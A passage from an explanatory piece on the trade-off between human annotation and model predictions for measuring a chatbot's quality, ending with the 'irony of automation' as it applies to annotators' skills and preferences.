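| None | 70 | ±0.4 |

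With 20 answers, the estimate is less certain, and its wider margin of error reflects that. With none, the estimate is 6 points too high, but its margin of error is the smallest of the three because it reflects only how much the 10,000 predictions vary. The developer could keep subtracting last year's 6 points, but that works only while the predictions stay wrong by the same amount. A new chatbot or a different group of users could change the error, and the developer would need new answers to measure the change. At $20 an hour and five minutes each, the 200 answers cost about $330.

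Resuming the surveys later might not fully repair the damage. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less able they are to step in when it fails. She called this an irony of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues apply it to AI agents. Annotators who had stopped checking code or arguments would have lost some of their skill at it. People don't need practice to know whether a reply hurt them, so their experience reports should stay more reliable, but their preferences could still have changed. After several years of reading rhymed poems from a chatbot, they might sincerely prefer rhyme, and the developer would have no record of what they had liked before.
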